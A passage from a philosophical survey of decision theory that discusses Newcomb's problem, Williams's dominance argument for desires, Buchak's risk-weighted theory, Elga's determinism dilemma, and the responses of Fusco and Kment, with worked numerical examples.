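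His theorem, which applies a result of de Finetti's, assumes finitely many worlds and propositions. It states that some other set of desires dominates the agent's unless there is a probability function λ such that, for every proposition A,

d(A) = Σ λ(w) × v_A(w).

To avoid domination, then, desires must be expected actual values under some probability function.

In Newcomb's problem, with utility in thousands of dollars, the actual values of taking one box and taking both are 1,000 and 1,001 if the opaque box is full, and 0 and 1 if it is empty. EDT's desires are 990 and 11. If the box is full, their inaptness is

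(990 − 1,000)² + (11 − 1,001)² = 100 + 980,100 = 980,200.

If the box is empty, it is 990² + 10², which is also 980,200.

| Desire for one box | Desire for both boxes | Inaptness if full | Inaptness if empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 11 | 980,200 | 980,200 |
| 500 | 501 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The desires in the second row are closer to the actual values in both cases, so the evidentialist can know this without opening the box. We can see why by plotting each pair of desires as a point on a plane. The two possible pairs of actual values are the ends of a line segment, and the points on the segment are their weighted averages. EDT's point is far from the segment, and moving it to the nearest point on the segment, (500, 501), brings it closer to both ends.

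### What the dominance argument assumes

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up absolute distances instead of squared ones, EDT's desires have an inaptness of 10 + 990 = 1,000 if the box is full and 990 + 10 = 1,000 if it is empty. The desires 500 and 501 also have an inaptness of 1,000 in both cases. The two pairs of actual values are 2,000 apart by this measure, so the inaptness of any pair of desires must add up to at least 2,000 across the two cases. No pair can therefore do better than EDT's in both, and EDT's desires are no longer dominated.

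One reason to dislike absolute distance is that it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 60 per cent confident of heads in the early coin bet, whether or not they accept, would expect to come closest by desiring acceptance to degree 5, as if they were sure to win. With squared distance, the best desire is the expected actual value, 2.6. An evidentialist can agree about this case, where J is also 2.6, but will add that squared distance favours S over J in Newcomb's problem.

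Williams knows his choice of measure is controversial. He notes that a wider family of measures, the Bregman divergences, would also support the theorem, and he sketches a case for squared distance that would apply to both belief and desire. But he says much of his confidence in inaptness comes from how well it explains the rules of rational choice, which will not persuade someone who thinks it explains the wrong rules.

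It is also unclear how much inaptness matters to choice. Williams points out that an agent will choose the better of two options if its desire for each is off from that option's actual value by less than half the difference between the two values. In Newcomb's problem the difference is 1, so each desire would have to be off by less than 0.5, and neither pair in the table comes close. If we swap the second pair, so that the agent desires one box to degree 501 and both boxes to degree 500, the agent now takes one box, but the inaptness rises only from 500,000 to 500,002. Nearly all of EDT's extra inaptness therefore comes from the large gap between 990 and 11 rather than from preferring one box.

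A further assumption connects λ to the agent's beliefs. The theorem requires desires to be expected actual values under *some* probability function, which need not be the agent's own. For the agent in the earlier coin bet with credences of 0.4 in accept-heads, 0.1 in accept-tails, 0.1 in reject-heads and 0.4 in reject-tails, EDT values accepting at 3.8 and rejecting at 0. These are the expected actual values for someone who is 80 per cent confident of heads, so nothing dominates EDT's desires if we consider only the two acts.

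Domination returns if we include the agent's hopes about the coin. J(heads) is (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 0)/0.5 = 4, and J(tails) is (0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0)/0.5 = −0.2. Assume that the agent would have made the same choice however the coin had landed. Then the actual value of heads is 5 if the agent accepts and 0 if it rejects, so a desire of 4 requires λ to give accepting a probability of 0.8. The actual value of tails is −1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it rejects, so a desire of −0.2 requires a probability of 0.2, and no λ can give accepting both probabilities. But the agent doesn't choose how the coin lands, and an evidentialist could say that its attitude to heads reflects how good the news of heads would be, not what heads would bring about.

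Williams identifies the weights λ with the agent's credences mainly by claiming that credences are whatever plays a certain part in practical reasoning. In an ideally rational agent, λ plays that part. An evidentialist can reply that credences guide action through conditional probabilities. The weight of 0.8 on heads is then the agent's credence in heads given that it accepts, and its credence in heads is still 0.5.

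Williams also has a version without this claim, which adds the inaccuracy of the agent's credences to the inaptness of its desires. An agent avoids domination on the combined measure only if λ equals its credences. But the sum depends on the units of utility. If we measure the payoffs in Newcomb's problem in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, inaptness becomes a million times larger while inaccuracy stays the same. An agent with more accurate beliefs but less apt desires than another could therefore do better overall in one unit and worse in the other. Williams says that this objection would be devastating unless accuracy and aptness are comparable, and that anyone who holds the orthodox view of utility should go back to his main argument.

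The assumption an evidentialist is most likely to reject is that desires should match what *would* result from an act. Williams considers this assumption modest and adds that the argument also works with other accounts of actual value. If the score is based on the predictor's accuracy, taking one box has a value of 1,000 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while taking both has a value of 1 if it is correct and 1,001 if it is wrong. EDT's desires for the two acts, 990 and 11, are the averages of these values with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so nothing dominates them.

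CDT can be the theory that fails by this standard. An agent who is 90 per cent confident of taking one box has causal worths of 892 and 893. Their inaptness is 108² + 892² = 807,328 whether or not the prediction is correct, while desires of 500 and 501 would again have an inaptness of 500,000 in both cases.

The accuracy-based score is an odd standard, and the counterfactual one is much more natural. But the theorem can't justify the counterfactual standard, because it implies that desires are defective if they don't fit whatever standard we supply. Williams himself shows how a hedonist could use it. If we measure the goodness of worlds by pleasure alone, the theorem implies that anyone who cares about something else has defective desires, however coherent those desires are.

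### Other theories without a score

If lacking a score is a defect, EDT isn't the only theory that has it. In a 2013 book, Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst that could happen. For a bet with two outcomes, the agent starts with the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². For this agent, with even credence in heads and tails, accepting the early coin bet is worth

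−1 + 0.25 × 6 = $0.50.

The theory fails the mixture test. Accepting is worth $5 to someone certain of heads and −$1 to someone certain of tails. These average to $2, but the theory values accepting at $0.50 for someone whose credences are an equal mixture of theirs.

Williams notes that his argument rules out Buchak's theory too. Suppose another ticket pays on the same terms if the coin landed tails. The cautious agent values each ticket at 0.5. However the coin landed, one ticket has an actual value of 5 and the other −1, so the inaptness is 4.5² + 1.5² = 22.5. Valuing each ticket at 2 would reduce the inaptness to 3² + 3² = 18.

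A follower of Buchak can reply that these figures express how much a cautious person wants each ticket on its own, not estimates of the tickets' actual values. The same person would value the two tickets together at a sure $4. Anyone who finds this reasonable has a counterexample to the claim that every rational theory needs a score. Williams's argument implies that it is irrational, and a reader who agrees will not be troubled that EDT and Buchak's theory both fail this requirement.

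Either way, both Buchak's followers and evidentialists can accept that the first ticket's actual value is 5 or −1, and deny only that its unconditional average is the number to maximise.

Lewis's CDT is a more awkward case for a causalist critic, because it has no score either but still recommends taking both boxes. The missing score therefore can't explain why EDT recommends taking one. A causalist could give up Lewis's theory for Stalnaker's, or keep a score for Lewis's theory in the coin bet by considering only agents who match their credences to known chances. EDT would also have to be restricted, to agents who think that the choice and the coin are independent, but this is harder to defend. Many philosophers think that ignoring known chances is irrational, whereas an agent who faces a reliable predictor seems right to treat its own choice as evidence.

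### Elga's dilemma

Having a score may not be enough for a good theory. Deterministic laws are one source of trouble. Under such laws, the complete state of the world at one time settles everything that happens later. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, explains what the standard theory of counterfactuals then implies: if the agent had chosen differently, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Causalists usually advise agents to hold fixed whatever they can't influence. But *Decision-making under determinism* observes that the agent can influence neither the laws nor the past, which together logically settle what the agent does. So the agent can't hold both fixed while considering an act they rule out.

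Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) turns this into a dilemma with two cases adapted from Ahmed's. Suppose an agent thinks that D, a deterministic theory of the laws, is probably true. In "Betting on the laws", the agent raises its hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. It cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to it, and being wrong is worth 0. Surely it should endorse D.

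In "Newcomb on the past", the agent has the same credences and the same two acts. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand now. The agent strongly wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep its hand down. It can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so by the reasoning that favours taking both boxes, it should keep its hand down.

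Stalnaker's CDT needs a selection function for these cases. Suppose the function keeps the past fixed and lets the laws give way. If the agent in fact denies D and D is true, then the nearest world where it endorses D has the same past but breaks D, so the endorsement would have been false. Suppose also that if D is false, it would still have been false had the agent acted differently. The scores in "Betting on the laws" are then:

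| World | Endorsing D | Denying D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true, agent endorses it | 1 | 1 |
| D is true, agent denies it | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0 | 1 |

Denying D scores at least as high as endorsing it in every world. An agent who is 90 per cent confident of D, and considers itself equally likely to endorse or deny D, has credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 in the three rows. CDT values endorsing D at 0.45 and denying it at 0.55, so under CDT the agent should deny D despite being 90 per cent sure of it. This is bad advice, even though the score does not depend on credences and its expectation is correct. If the choice is no evidence about D, EDT values endorsing D at 0.9 and denying it at 0.1.

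A selection function that keeps the laws fixed gives the right answer here. But with that function, if D is true, the past would have been whatever D required for the agent's act. Raising the hand would have made H true, so CDT recommends the equivalent of taking one box in "Newcomb on the past".

Elga proves that no clever choice of selection function can give both answers. Like Zhang's theorem, his proof covers all theories that value an act by supposing it, including EDT and the versions of CDT that work by imaging. Write P_R for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand, and P_N for those on the supposition that it does not. To recommend endorsing D, a theory needs

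P_R(D) > P_N(not D).

To recommend keeping the hand down in the other case, however much the agent cares about H, it needs

P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H),

because otherwise a large enough concern for H would outweigh the slight preference.

If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H). If the agent keeps its hand down and H is true, D must be false, so P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D). Putting these together,

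P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D),

which contradicts the first requirement. The same chain shows why we can't simply hold D and H fixed under both suppositions. That would give P(D) ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − P(D), so the agent's credence in D could be at most one half.

This result needn't trouble evidentialists, who reject the verdict on "Newcomb on the past" anyway. Elga surveys several responses open to causalists. They could claim that the agent does influence which laws hold, or that choosing between acts isn't a genuine decision when the laws permit only one of them. When supposing an act, they could also hold the laws fixed if the agent is betting on the laws, and the past fixed if the agent is betting on the past. Such a theory could still satisfy the Expectation Condition, because the two cases differ only in what the agent cares about, and the condition allows the score to vary with the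 utilities. But its defenders would have to say which facts to hold fixed when the agent cares about both the laws and the past. Elga, a causalist, doesn't choose between the options.

Another case makes the difficulty plainer. Let B be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that the agent won't raise its arm. The agent is certain of determinism, and must choose between two bets on B:

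| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent can't influence B, raising the arm scores $9 more in both columns. But B is true exactly when the agent doesn't raise its arm, so the agent is certain to lose $1 if it raises its arm and win $1 if it doesn't. *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses bets with these payoffs to argue that CDT is false. The bets also cast doubt on the certainty premise, because the agent is certain that raising its arm has the higher score.

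### Fusco's reply

Fusco defends CDT by questioning whether the agent uses the same credences in both of Elga's cases. As an agent deliberates, it becomes more confident that it will do one act, and this changes its credences about anything its act is evidence for. Since the two cases offer different prizes, deliberation can lead to different credences in each.

She illustrates the idea with an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that the agent would go. The agent is initially 75 per cent confident that the money is in Hoboken, so the causal worth of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. As the agent becomes surer of staying, the causal worth of staying rises towards $10.

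In a different problem, the predictor has paid $20 into the agent's bank account if she predicted Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going to Secaucus is $5 better whatever the agent's credences, as in Newcomb's problem. An agent that starts with the same credences in both problems can therefore stay in one and go to Secaucus in the other, and its credences will differ between the two by the time it acts. If it faced both problems at once, the combined payoffs would create a new problem in which neither act is better under both predictions. In Fusco's view, Elga's proof shows only that no single credence function can support both of his verdicts at the moment of action.

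This explains the New Jersey cases well, but it is harder to apply to the bet on D. Fusco holds that CDT recommends the equivalent of taking both boxes in "Newcomb on the past" whatever the agent's credences about its own act. If so, P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) still holds for the credences the agent reaches while deliberating about the bet on D. Elga's chain then applies to those credences by themselves, so endorsing D can't come out ahead. The table of scores also shows this when the selection function keeps the past fixed, because denying D scores at least as high as endorsing it in every row, and deliberation changes only the weights on the rows. To recommend endorsing D, CDT would have to suppose acts differently in the two cases, which is one of the options Elga lists.

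### Kment's mixed account

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment changes the score. The *real value* of an act is the value of the outcome in the possible worlds where the agent does the act and every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect stays the same. These facts include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. If the laws and the past rule an act out, there are no such worlds, and the act's real value is undefined. Kment therefore evaluates an act by the agent's expectation of its real value, conditional on that value being defined.

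In the bet on B, raising the arm has a real value only if the past and the laws lead the agent to raise it, in which case the agent loses $1. Not raising it has a real value only if they lead the agent not to raise it, in which case the agent wins $1. Kment's theory recommends not raising it, as EDT does.

More generally, the theory agrees with EDT for agents who are certain that facts beyond their influence determine their choice, and with Stalnaker's CDT for agents who are certain that such facts leave every option open. For everyone else, an act's value is a weighted average of its evidential worth, calculated assuming the choice is predetermined, and its causal worth, assuming it is not. The weight on the evidential worth is the agent's credence that the choice is predetermined, given that the act is possible.

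This weight matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that whether its choice is predetermined is independent of which choice it makes and how accurate the predictor is. With the usual sums of money, the evidential part favours one box by $979,000, and the causal part favours both boxes by only $1,000. The agent should then take one box, as EDT recommends, if its credence that its choice is predetermined is more than about 0.2 per cent.

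Conditioning on an act's being possible can also have surprising results. In one of Kment's examples, an agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and gives these credences to three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and determines that the agent denies it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and determines that the agent asserts it | 0.1 |
| L is false, and the agent could do either | 0.3 |

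The agent is 70 per cent confident of L, and its choice is no evidence about L. But asserting L is possible only in the last two rows, where the probability of L is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. Denying L is possible only in the first and last rows, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The agent should therefore deny L according to Kment's theory, whereas EDT recommends asserting it. Kment finds the advice to deny L plausible on reflection, but anyone who thinks people should bet on the laws they believe in will find it hard to accept.

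Kment presents real value as an account of objective value and holds that rational agents aim to maximise it, but the theory has no score in Bacon's sense. For agents who are certain that their choices are predetermined, it gives the same values as J, and the proof of Theorem 1 applies to those agents too. The proof required an act to have two different scores in a world where the agent doesn't do it. According to Kment, the act has no value in that world if facts beyond the agent's influence ruled it out there.
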